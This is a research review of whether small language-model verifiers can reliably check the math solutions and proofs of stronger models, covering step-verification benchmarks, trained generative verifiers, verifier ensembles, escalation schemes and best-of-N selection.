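These judgements compare pairs of answers, and the judge knows that one is better. A step verifier has no such hint, and it doesn't need to be able to solve the whole problem to check one step.

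### Models that check their own steps

Hard2Verify provides some step-level evidence. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own solutions. For all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

These models caught some of their own mistakes, so a model can sometimes recognize an error in a step that it failed to write correctly. Pandit and colleagues cautiously conclude that verifiers may not have to be as powerful as the policies they check.

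Comparing the share of steps a model judges correctly with the share it writes correctly makes verification look easier than it is, because a verdict has only two possible values. A model that accepts every step of its own solution is right about exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so the two shares are equal before it does any checking. If six of ten steps are correct, accepting all ten makes both shares 60%. If the model instead rejects one wrong step and accepts the other nine, it judges 70% of the steps correctly, even though it misses three of the four errors.

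The share of steps a model judges correctly exceeds the share written correctly whenever the model rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. This is a low standard, which a verifier can meet while missing most wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4's published scores for the whole benchmark imply that it accepted about 97% of correct steps and caught only 44% of wrong ones. On a solution with 55% correct steps, a verifier with those rates would judge about 73% of the steps correctly.

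Hard2Verify also lowers the share of steps written correctly by counting steps that rest on an earlier mistake as wrong. The share is therefore weak evidence of how many of those steps the model could have written from a correct starting point. A single failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, because it might succeed on a second try.

How well these models judged other models' steps is more relevant to weak verifiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It may have rejected more of GPT-5's steps because they were harder for it to justify, or because it prefers its own way of writing. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right.

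### Small verifiers and olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that small models miss errors they are able to find. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested two leading models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and four smaller open ones (gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). The models judged whole proofs that language models had written for olympiad-level problems. The proofs came from three existing datasets and had been graded by people. Where the grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

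Each model judged every proof three times with each of three prompts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a model gave the same verdict all three times. The small models were up to 25 points less consistent than the leading ones.

The small models made more errors than the leading models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs (errors the paper calls false negatives). Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false rejection rate was 1.1 points higher.

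The prompt mattered as much as the model. One of the three prompts required a strict check of every step. It brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at its high reasoning setting. Naik and colleagues suspect that models checking a proof step by step miss how a later part resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

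When the researchers read the checks of flawed proofs that models had accepted, they found two common patterns:

- **Repeating the error.** The verifier restates the faulty reasoning and approves it. In one case gpt-oss-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without looking further into it.
- **Repairing the proof.** The verifier notices that something is missing, makes up an argument to fill the gap and accepts the proof without reporting the gap. In another case gpt-oss-120B supplied a central justification that the proof lacked.

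A verifier that repeats an error may be unable to detect it. But one that repairs a proof may have handled the mathematics better than the policy did, and failed because it judged the repaired argument instead of the written one. Both patterns were common in all the models, including the leading ones.

### Twelve ways to look for an error

Naik and colleagues then tested whether gpt-oss-120B could find the errors by looking for them in different ways. They took 200 proofs from one of the datasets, 140 flawed and 60 correct. The dataset doesn't include the locations of the errors, so GPT-5 Mini found and explained them using a correct proof and the grading guidelines. The researchers checked 15 of its 140 explanations themselves.

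Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the task of writing prompts until at least one of them led gpt-oss-120B to the right error in every flawed proof. In a further query, gpt-oss-120B compared each explanation with GPT-5 Mini's, so that rejecting a proof for the wrong reason didn't count.

The search produced 12 prompts. One has the verifier look for conclusions that don't follow from their premises, and another has it search for counterexamples to each lemma. A third makes use of the verifier's habit of repairing proofs by having it try to fix the proof and reject any proof that needs a real repair.

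Using all the prompts together, gpt-oss-120B found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs (the paper's introduction says 135). No single prompt came close to that total. With the strictest, which tells the model to assume a proof is wrong until it is completely convinced otherwise, it found 108.

The same prompts worked less well for other models. gpt-oss-20B flagged 137 errors, and its explanation matched GPT-5 Mini's for about 117 of them (85.4%). Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, with about 76 matching. Even with 12 prompts, Qwen3.5-35B flagged little more than half of the errors for the right reason. Some of the rest may have been beyond its ability, but the prompts were written for gpt-oss-120B and may also suit Qwen less well.

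For gpt-oss-120B, the result suggests that most of the errors it normally misses are within its ability to find. There are several reasons to treat 137 as an upper estimate:

- One language model annotated the errors and another compared the explanations, with little checking by people. If GPT-5 Mini described an error wrongly, gpt-oss-120B could get credit for making the same mistake.
- The search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, so they may find fewer errors in new ones.
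- Some of the prompts contain specific mathematical hints, although Claude Code had instructions to keep them general. One warns that removing any edge from a star-shaped graph separates off a single vertex. Another lists faulty inferences about prime powers. Part of the knowledge needed to find an error may therefore have come from the prompt.

Pooling the 12 prompts does not make a good verifier either. If a single objection were enough to reject a proof, the pool would find more errors but also reject more correct proofs. On the full dataset of 1,000 proofs, individual prompts falsely rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and the pool would reject at least as many as its strictest prompt. Even if each prompt falsely rejected only 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, the 12 together would reject 72% of them.

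### A vote among prompts

To get a usable verifier, Naik and colleagues ran a second search for the combination of prompts with the highest balanced accuracy. The resulting verifier calls the model 12 times for each proof. Five calls repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a specialized prompt, such as one to check whether the proof satisfies the conditions of every theorem it uses. The verifier accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

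The vote improved every open model on every dataset. On ProofBench, one of the three datasets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. This put it ahead of both leading models in balanced accuracy on that dataset, although they judged each proof with a single call.

The vote reduces false rejections, but it also lets through some errors that individual prompts find. Up to four of the 12 calls can object to a proof without changing the result, so an error that only one or two prompts reveal doesn't lead to a rejection. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120B with the vote accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting also accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, but GPT-5.2 at its high setting accepted only 5%. The vote closed much of the gap, but gpt-oss-120B still accepted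 almost three times as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2. The comparison also slightly favours gpt-oss-120B, because the search tuned its prompts on a fifth of these proofs.

Two variations help explain why the vote works. When the researchers merged all the instructions into one long prompt, the models did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. When they repeated the best single prompt 12 times and used the best voting threshold for it, the models did worse than with the varied prompts, so more attempts alone don't account for the gain. A model that almost always misses an error when it reads a proof one way may find it when it reads the proof another way, so an apparent blind spot may depend on the prompt.

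The study measures how well the models spot flaws in proofs. It didn't have them solve the problems or prove individual steps, so it doesn't establish whether they could have produced the proofs they judged.

### The missing experiment

Answering this directly would require measuring, for every step, whether the verifier can prove the step and whether it judges the step correctly. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured both. Sun and colleagues come closest, but they compare solving whole problems with judging pairs of answers. ProofGap tests only whether models can prove steps, and Hard2Verify tests only whether they can judge them.

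The experiment could begin with solutions in which experts have marked every step. For each correct step, the verifier would receive the problem and the earlier steps and try several times to prove the next one, with Lean or an expert checking the proofs. In a separate session, it would judge the same step in the ordinary way. Each step then belongs in one of four groups:

| | Judges the step correctly | Judges the step wrongly |
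|---|---|---|
| Can prove the step | Success within its ability | Failure to use its ability |
| Cannot prove the step | Lucky guess, or a judgement based on weaker evidence | Failure beyond its ability |

The rows give the error rates on steps within and beyond the verifier's ability, and the right-hand column gives the share of failures in each group.

For wrong steps, researchers could instead tell the verifier that the step is false and ask for a counterexample or an explanation of the flaw. If the verifier succeeds with this hint but accepts the step without it, it missed an error that it was able to explain. Steps that are true but poorly justified should form a separate group, because the verifier has to notice a gap that it may be able to fill.

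The result would depend on how many attempts the verifier gets at each step. A verifier that fails to prove a step in one attempt may succeed in one of 50, and each such success moves a step from the bottom row to the top. The share of its failures that fall on steps beyond its ability would then shrink, even though its judgements had not changed. Researchers would therefore have to report this share at several attempt limits, including one that uses about as much computation as an ordinary check.

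A difference between the rows also wouldn't prove that the verifier misjudges steps because it couldn't have produced them. Long, complicated steps are hard to prove, and they may be hard to judge for unrelated reasons, such as the number of details. It would help to give the verifier a proof of a step it couldn't prove and see whether it then accepts the step. Krumdick and colleagues did something similar for whole answers, using human references.

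Much of the data needed to answer this question already exists. ProofGap has results for eight models on the same 280 steps, so researchers would only need to collect those models' verdicts to fill in the table for correct steps. For wrong steps, they could alter ProofGap's true ones, but such errors may not resemble those that policies make. Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps from real solutions, and the verifiers it tested accepted hundreds of them. It has fewer false rejections, with gpt-oss-120B rejecting 59 correct steps. If that model could prove about half of those steps, the estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

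## How far can a small verifier be improved without making it larger?

A small verifier can become much more accurate without gaining parameters. Developers can train it to reason about each step, let it think for longer, give it tools, combine it with other verifiers, or have it pass doubtful cases to a stronger one. A 7B model trained to reason about each step has outperformed a 72B one on ProcessBench. But most verifiers trained this way learned from larger models, which would not be available to a developer checking the most capable model in existence.

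### Training a verifier to reason about each step

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained generative verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to check reasoning steps. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests the step. It reads the program's output, then answers "Yes" or "No" on whether the step is correct.

Zhao and colleagues took their training solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, which attempted 7,500 competition problems. To label a step, they had another 7B model finish the solution from that point 32 to 128 times. They counted the step as correct if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% is wrong by this rule but correct by the hard label, which requires only one successful continuation. Using this rule instead of the hard label raised the 7B verifier's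 balanced F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote the analyses and programs that the verifiers learned from. A language model also judged every step, and the researchers discarded any solution where its verdicts differed from the labels. This removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 training examples.

The table gives the balanced F1 for finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

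| Verifier | One check | Eight checks combined |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 7B model with the same labels, but no written reasoning | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 | – |

The 7B model beats the 72B PRM only when it checks each solution eight times. Most of its gain over the version without written reasoning comes from the analyses. A version trained on analyses alone scored 78.8 with eight checks, so the programs added less than two points.

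The smaller verifier probably doesn't use less compute than the 72B PRM, which processes a solution once and generates no text. For a 500-token solution, the same compute would let a 7B model process about 5,100 tokens, or 640 for each of eight checks. Reading the solution takes 500 of those 640, leaving about 140 for analysing every step and writing the programs.

The result also provides little evidence about verifying strong policies. The 72B PRM did much worse on Hard2Verify, and GenPRM was not tested on it.

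Khalifa and colleagues used far less training data for their verifier, ThinkPRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled set, and kept only the checks that were not too long and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 steps, or roughly 1% of the labels in the set. The largest of their four verifiers has 32 billion parameters and took 4.5 hours to train on one GPU.

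The researchers tested the verifiers on whole solutions to ProcessBench's olympiad problems. The F1 for deciding whether a solution contained a mistake rose for all four models, and by more than 70 points for the smallest, a 1.5B model. A thousand training examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and part of the gain came from fixing checks that had looped or run on without reaching a usable verdict. Still, the 14B verifier also did better than a scoring PRM that the researchers trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels.

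When Khalifa and colleagues selected checks for the 1.5B model using labels from continuations instead of human labels, it did about as well. A verifier that checks steps in sequence becomes more likely to reject later steps after it rejects one, even if the later steps are correct.

For ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 63,000 checks by the larger Qwen3-32B. They took the step labels from the larger model's majority votes, so they needed neither human labels nor known answers. The trained model scored 67.5 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from single checks.

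When Qwen3-32B was shown the reference answer, its labels led to a slightly lower score, 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer made the model focus on the outcome, so it accepted flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't.

ScalePRM's best verifier gives only verdicts. A version that also writes out its reasoning scored lower, at 65.7, whereas written reasoning helped GenPRM a great deal. The base models may explain the difference, since GenPRM's were already trained to reason at length and ScalePRM's were not.

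### Training on whole proofs

Continuations can't be used to label proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used other models as judges instead. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged it once. A proof was kept only if all five verdicts agreed.

People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with a different combination of problem source, prompt and policy. The researchers discarded the 12 groups whose labels were too unreliable. In the remaining groups, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked. The audit took less than 100 hours. The researchers estimate that labelling all of the roughly 20,900 training proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

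Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the verifiers, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each verifier wrote a check of a proof and received a reward if its verdict matched the label. A guess is right about half the time, so this training can reinforce nonsense that happens to end in the right verdict. The researchers therefore had another model read the checks and cancel the reward for any that were repetitive or incoherent. They also tried training on the judges' written reasoning, but the verifiers' own reasoning got worse.

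On 238 proofs that people had labelled, average accuracy rose at every size:

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14B | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32B | 72.5% | 82.4% |

Training did not make up for size here. The three models were almost equally accurate before training, but the larger ones gained more from the same method, which left the three nearly six points apart.

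The 8B model improved by catching about 57% of the paper's 97 flawed proofs, up from about 44%, though it still accepted more than two in five. The overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of correct proofs both before and after.

Training helped less on unfamiliar styles of writing, raising the 8B model's accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 points on versions of the test proofs written like forum posts, textbooks or research articles. Variety in the training data also mattered. An 8B model trained on proofs from a narrower range of prompts scored 69.9% on the original test, below the untrained model, but it also had only a third as much training data.

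### Verifiers with stronger teachers

A small verifier taught by a stronger model doesn't show that weak supervision is enough on its own. All four projects relied on larger models for at least some of their main results:

| Verifier | Sizes | Source of the labels | Source of the written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Continuations by a 7B model, filtered by a judging model | QwQ-32B |
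| ThinkPRM | 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | People | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| ScalePRM | 14B | Votes by Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| ProofVerifier | 8B, 14B, 32B | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human audits | The verifier itself |

Most of the base models had also been trained on a stronger model's output. All the GenPRM and ProofVerifier models, and every ThinkPRM model except the largest, started from models trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

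The teacher may limit what the verifier can learn. QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, more than any of the GenPRM models it taught, even when they combine eight checks. But a verifier can do better than its teachers. On the 238 proofs, the 32B ProofVerifier scored 82.4%, compared with about 74.5% for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its training labels were based on five unanimous verdicts, which made them more reliable than any single teacher's judgements. On a separate set of proofs, however, it scored 81.3%, slightly below Gemini's 82.7%.

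Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing weak supervision alone. They repeated their procedure with Qwen2.5-14B as the labelling model, so the same model wrote the solutions, labelled them and learned from the labels. The resulting verifier scored 65.1 with majority votes and 61.8 with single checks. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the model scored 52.2 without this training, using a vote over eight answers. The prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that a model can become a much better verifier by learning from its own judgements.

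The labelled solutions in that test came from a policy exactly as strong as the labelling model. If a much stronger policy had written them, the labelling model would probably have missed more of their errors, and the verifier would have learned to miss them too. A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that the labelling model makes most of the time.

### More thinking or more votes

A verifier can use extra computation for one longer check or for several short ones. Pandit and colleagues compared these options on individual steps in Hard2Verify. When they raised gpt-oss-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, its balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9. The larger gpt-oss-120B gained slightly more, and GPT-5's score rose by about 12%.

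To test short checks, the researchers sampled 32 judgements of each solution from gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting. They repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of these and took the majority verdict on each step. The balanced F1 hardly changed with more votes and stayed well below the score at the high setting.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, so thinking longer about each step helps more than making several rushed judgements. Another explanation is that majority voting makes a verifier better at catching the errors it usually catches and worse at catching those it usually misses. A majority of 15 independent checks catches an error 95% of the time if each check has a 70% chance of catching it, but only 21% of the time if each check has a 40% chance.

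These effects may roughly cancel out on Hard2Verify. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20B accepted 93% of the correct steps. If it accepted about as many at the low setting, its balanced F1 of 59.7 there means it caught only about 44% of the incorrect steps.

Voting has worked better on easier material. Voting over eight checks raised the 7B GenPRM's score on ProcessBench by more than five points. When Khalifa and colleagues used a verifier to select solutions to competition problems, several checks did about as well as one longer check with the same number of tokens, and slightly better at some token budgets. Voting may also help more when each check is careful, which the Hard2Verify experiment didn't test, or when the checks differ, as in Naik and colleagues' ensemble of prompts.

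Longer thinking doesn't help every verifier. Khalifa and colleagues used phrases such as "Let's verify again" to prompt verifiers to recheck their work. On 200 olympiad-level problems, the untrained model's F1 fell once its checks exceeded 16,000 tokens, while the trained 14B verifier made better use of the extra length.

### Combining weak verifiers

Different verifiers can make different mistakes, so a group may be more reliable than any of its members. A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weighting the verifiers by reliability solves this, but measuring reliability normally requires many labelled answers. Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) present in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It judges whole answers rather than individual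 steps.

Weaver first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection. It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, meaning that for answers already known to be correct or incorrect, one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Under this assumption, any agreement beyond chance must come from the verifiers' ability to recognize correct answers.

Let A be a verifier's acceptance rate, C its catch rate and d = A + C − 1, which is 0 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Let π be the share of answers that are correct. For verifiers 1 and 2, define the excess agreement c₁₂ as the probability that both accept an answer, minus the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. Under the independence assumption,

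c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂.

Three verifiers give three such equations, which one can solve for each d. For example,

d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / [c₂₃π(1 − π)].

Suppose half of the answers are correct and the excess agreements are c₁₂ = 0.06, c₁₃ = 0.03 and c₂₃ = 0.02. Then d₁ is 0.6, so verifier 1 has a balanced accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives 70% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3. These results assume that the verifiers do better than chance, because the negative square root would fit equally well. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then determines A and C separately.

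Weaver fits all pairs of verifiers at once instead of solving for three at a time. It estimates π from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data, or five to ten questions.

These rates determine how much each vote counts. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by A / (1 − C), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − A) / C. Suppose the three verifiers have acceptance rates of 90%, 80% and 70% and catch rates of 70%, 60% and 50%. If the best one rejects an answer and the other two accept it, a majority vote would accept the answer, but weighting the votes changes even odds to 1/7 × 2 × 1.4 = 0.4, or a 29% chance that the answer is correct.

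Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write 100 answers to each question in four test sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their method, Weaver, combined 33 verifiers to choose one of the answers, and its choice was correct 87.7% of the time on average. The most common answer was correct 72.2% of the time, and the answer with the highest unweighted average score from ten leading reward models was correct 69.1% of the time.

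Correlated errors can make this method fail badly. Suppose verifier 2 in the example is replaced by an exact copy of verifier 3, whose balanced accuracy is 60%. Because the two copies always agree, the equations give an estimate of 99% for their balanced accuracy. The estimate for verifier 1 is 56%, although its true balanced accuracy is 80%. The combined verdict would then almost always follow the two worst verifiers.

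Real verifiers aren't exact copies of each other, and one pair of copies would do less harm among 33 verifiers. But verifiers with similar training data can make the same mistakes, and their agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a correct one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard problems.

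Some verifiers in the main experiment had 70 or 72 billion parameters, so not all of them were weak compared with the policy. In a smaller version, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and no verifier had more than about 8 billion parameters. Weaver's average accuracy there was 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting, so a group of small verifiers can help a policy of similar size.

Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It retained about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the compute needed for verification by 99.97%. However, they trained it on 80% of the data for a task and tested it on the rest, so it is specialized for that task. Training it also requires scores from the larger verifiers.

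### Tools and several rounds of checking

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier run Python, so it doesn't have to do all its arithmetic in words, and has it check each solution in two separate passes. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. The backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. In each pass, the verifier plans its checks, carries them out over several rounds with Python, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

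A single Qwen3-4B model performs both passes. It was trained first on 15,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the known answers, and then on 50,000 more examples with a reward for correct verdicts.

The new verifier chose among 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH-500, its choice was correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the original Qwen3-4B. On a 2024 olympiad qualifying exam, the figures were 53.3% and 36.7%, a difference of five problems out of 30. A 70B reward model scored only 55.4% on MATH-500, but it was a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 70.2% on the same test and did better than the new verifier on grade-school problems.

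Smaller versions did worse:

| Verifier | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 (Chinese university entrance exam) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.2% | 43.1% |
| 1.7B | 68.0% | 48.3% |
| 4B | 79.0% | 57.4% |

The paper describes these models as untrained, but the 4B scores are identical to the trained verifier's. Part of the improvement from 1.7B to 4B may therefore come from training. Even so, the 1.7B model with tools and two passes did worse than the original 4B model without them.

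The full procedure averaged 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. A 4B model that writes 8,349 tokens uses about as much computation as a 13B model that writes 2,560. The forward pass alone used about half as many tokens as the full procedure.

Tools seem to account for only part of the gain. The verifier ran code fewer than two times per solution on average, and a version without tools still beat the base model by a wide margin. Code is good at exposing a wrong calculation or a false identity, but it can't usually show that a proof has left out a case unless the verifier already has a specific case to check.

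### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger verifier

A weak verifier can decide some cases and leave the rest to a strong verifier, such as a human expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems that work this way. The weak verifier gives each response (a whole solution or a single step) a score w between 0 and 1. The system accepts the response if w is above an upper threshold, rejects it if w is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the strong verifier.

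Two thresholds are the best arrangement if the scores are calibrated, meaning that responses with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Suppose a false acceptance is as bad as running 20 strong checks, and a false rejection is as bad as running five. For a response with score w, the expected loss, measured in strong checks, is 20(1 − w) if it is accepted without a strong check and 5w if it is rejected without one. Accepting is therefore better than running a strong check when w is above 0.95, and rejecting is better when w is below 0.2.

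To be useful, the weak verifier needs scores that are calibrated and also close to 0 or 1 often enough to settle many cases without the strong verifier. If 60% of responses are correct, a verifier that scores every response 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would send every response to the strong verifier. Khalifa and colleagues note that generative verifiers' scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1 because of overconfidence. A system that relied on such scores would settle many cases wrongly.

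Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require calibration, because it adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier as spot checks. Without these checks, the system would never detect the wrong responses it was accepting.

If the target false acceptance rate is 5%, the upper threshold rises when a strong check finds a wrong response above it, and falls by a nineteenth as much when the check finds one below it. These movements balance when 5% of wrong responses score above the threshold. Because spot checks are rare, the algorithm gives each one extra weight to represent the cases it didn't check. It adjusts the lower threshold similarly to control false rejections.

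Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within their targets, apart from a margin due to the finite number of responses. They assume nothing about the problems, the policy or the quality of the weak verifier. This is useful when the policy keeps improving, because spot checks will reveal if the weak verifier starts to miss more errors.

The guarantee has limits, however:

- It doesn't limit how often the system needs the strong verifier. With a useless weak verifier, the system meets its targets by passing on nearly everything.
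- It treats the strong verifier's verdicts as the truth. If the strong verifier is another language model, the guarantee covers disagreements with that model, and errors that both verifiers miss don't count.
- It applies to the average over all responses so far. The false acceptances could still be concentrated on the hardest problems.

### Noise, inattention and missing knowledge

Whether a method helps depends on which of three causes makes the verifier miss an error. The first is noise, where the verifier catches the error in most checks but misses it in one. The second is inattention, where it could find the error but usually doesn't. The third is missing knowledge, where it can't recognize the error even if it looks in the right place.

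Majority voting reduces noise, but it makes the other two problems worse because an error that the verifier usually misses is almost certain to be missed after voting. Longer reasoning, training on written checks and tools mainly reduce inattention by making the verifier work through steps it would otherwise skim. For example, ThinkPRM's 1,000 training examples changed its behaviour far more than they could have improved its mathematical ability. Tools can also make up for weak arithmetic.

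A lack of knowledge is harder to fix. Training can supply some of it, but ProofVerifier's results suggest that small models gain less from the same training. Combining verifiers helps if one of them has the knowledge and its vote has enough weight to change the result. Escalation can supply knowledge that the small verifier lacks entirely, but only if the verifier gives doubtful scores to steps it doesn't understand or a spot check happens to include them.

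## Can a small verifier choose among a larger policy's answers?

A verifier can be useful even if it misjudges many steps. In best-of-N selection, it only has to give a correct solution the highest score. Researchers usually measure how often the chosen solution has the right final answer, even when the verifier scores every step.

### A large policy with a small verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested a verifier on grade-school math problems using GPT-3 models. They had a policy write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. On new problems, this verifier chose one of 100 solutions from the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter policy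 that wrote one solution per problem.

When the researchers varied the sizes of the policy and the verifier separately, a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell a policy's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly.

Part of the advantage comes from the larger policy, which writes more correct solutions, so even a random choice among them is right more often. Coarse heuristics also work best against obvious mistakes, which stronger policies make less often. The result is therefore weak evidence that a small verifier can choose well among a modern reasoning model's solutions.

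### Too many candidates

With more candidates, the policy is more likely to write at least one correct solution, but also a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues' 6B verifier chose correct solutions more often as the number of candidates rose to 400, and less often beyond that.

Suppose one solution in 500 is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance that a set of candidates contains such a solution is 18% for 100 candidates, 55% for 400 and 86% for 1,000. Taking a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions reduces the damage, because the wrong solutions with high scores may have different answers. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by taking the vote among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

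If the verifier only accepts or rejects solutions, accuracy levels off instead of falling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that returns a random accepted solution and fails if the verifier accepts none. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a problem, A the verifier's acceptance rate and C its catch rate. The chance that the verifier accepts any given solution is a = pA + (1 − p)(1 − C), and the chance that the system returns a correct solution after N attempts is

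[1 − (1 − a)^N] × pA/a.

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction pA/a is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N.

The verifier in the earlier ten-step example accepts about 60% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves once in 100 attempts, only 2.3% of the solutions the verifier accepts are correct. The system's success rate therefore cannot exceed 2.3%, and it is close to that limit after ten attempts. With a perfect verifier, the system would succeed 63% of the time after 100 attempts and almost always after 1,000.

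False acceptances matter less when there are few candidates. The paper proves that they lower the success rate by at most the false acceptance rate times the number of candidates. A verifier that accepts one in 1,000 wrong solutions therefore lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but could lower it far more with 1,000.

### How much the verifier adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, express the verifier gain as a formula:

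gain = pA / [pA + (1 − p)(1 − C)] − p,

where p is now the policy's accuracy over a whole set of problems. This is the improvement to expect if the policy keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one.

The table adds a third case to the two given earlier for the ten-step verifier, under the same assumptions. Here, the stronger policy's errors are subtler, so the verifier catches only 20% of wrong steps.

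| Policy's accuracy | Catch rate on steps | Accuracy of accepted solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70.4% | 20.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 95.5% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 91.4% | 1.4 |

The gain falls from 20.4 to 5.5 points only because the stronger policy makes fewer errors. The verifier removes 55% of the stronger policy's errors, compared with 41% of the weaker policy's. In the last row, the verifier is less accurate and removes only 14% of the errors.

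The formula also helps explain why Cobbe and colleagues did better with the large model as the policy. A much better verifier that caught 90% of wrong steps would raise the weaker policy's accuracy from 50% to 90.5%, only slightly above the 90% that the stronger policy reaches without a verifier.

These figures assume the policy has the same chance of success on every problem. Suppose instead that it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. About 70% of all accepted solutions are still correct, so the formula gives a gain of 20 points. But more attempts don't help with problems the policy never solves, so it still gets only half the problems right. Strong policies may be closer to this case, because many of their remaining errors are on problems they rarely solve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al.) avoids this distortion by calculating the share of correct solutions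 separately for each problem and then averaging.

Lu and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with actual results for 144 pairs of models. The policy wrote up to ten solutions to each problem and stopped when the verifier accepted one. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains, more strongly when the policy had ten attempts than when it had three. The formula can therefore help rank pairs of models, but a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of the gain correctly.

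### Verifiers from another family

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and judged whole solutions. The researchers compared models checking their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

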